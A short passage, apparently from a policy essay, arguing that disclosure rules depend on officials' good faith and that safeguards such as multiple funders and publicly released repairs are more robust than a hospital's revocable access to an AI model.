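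Legal safeguards work only if officials obey them and courts act quickly. The administration refused to hand over the framework documents after it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy, which is a reason not to rely on disclosure rules alone. Safeguards such as having several funders and releasing repairs publicly depend less on any one government's good faith. Once a hospital has installed a repair, officials can't easily take it back, even though they can turn off the hospital's access to an AI model in an afternoon.
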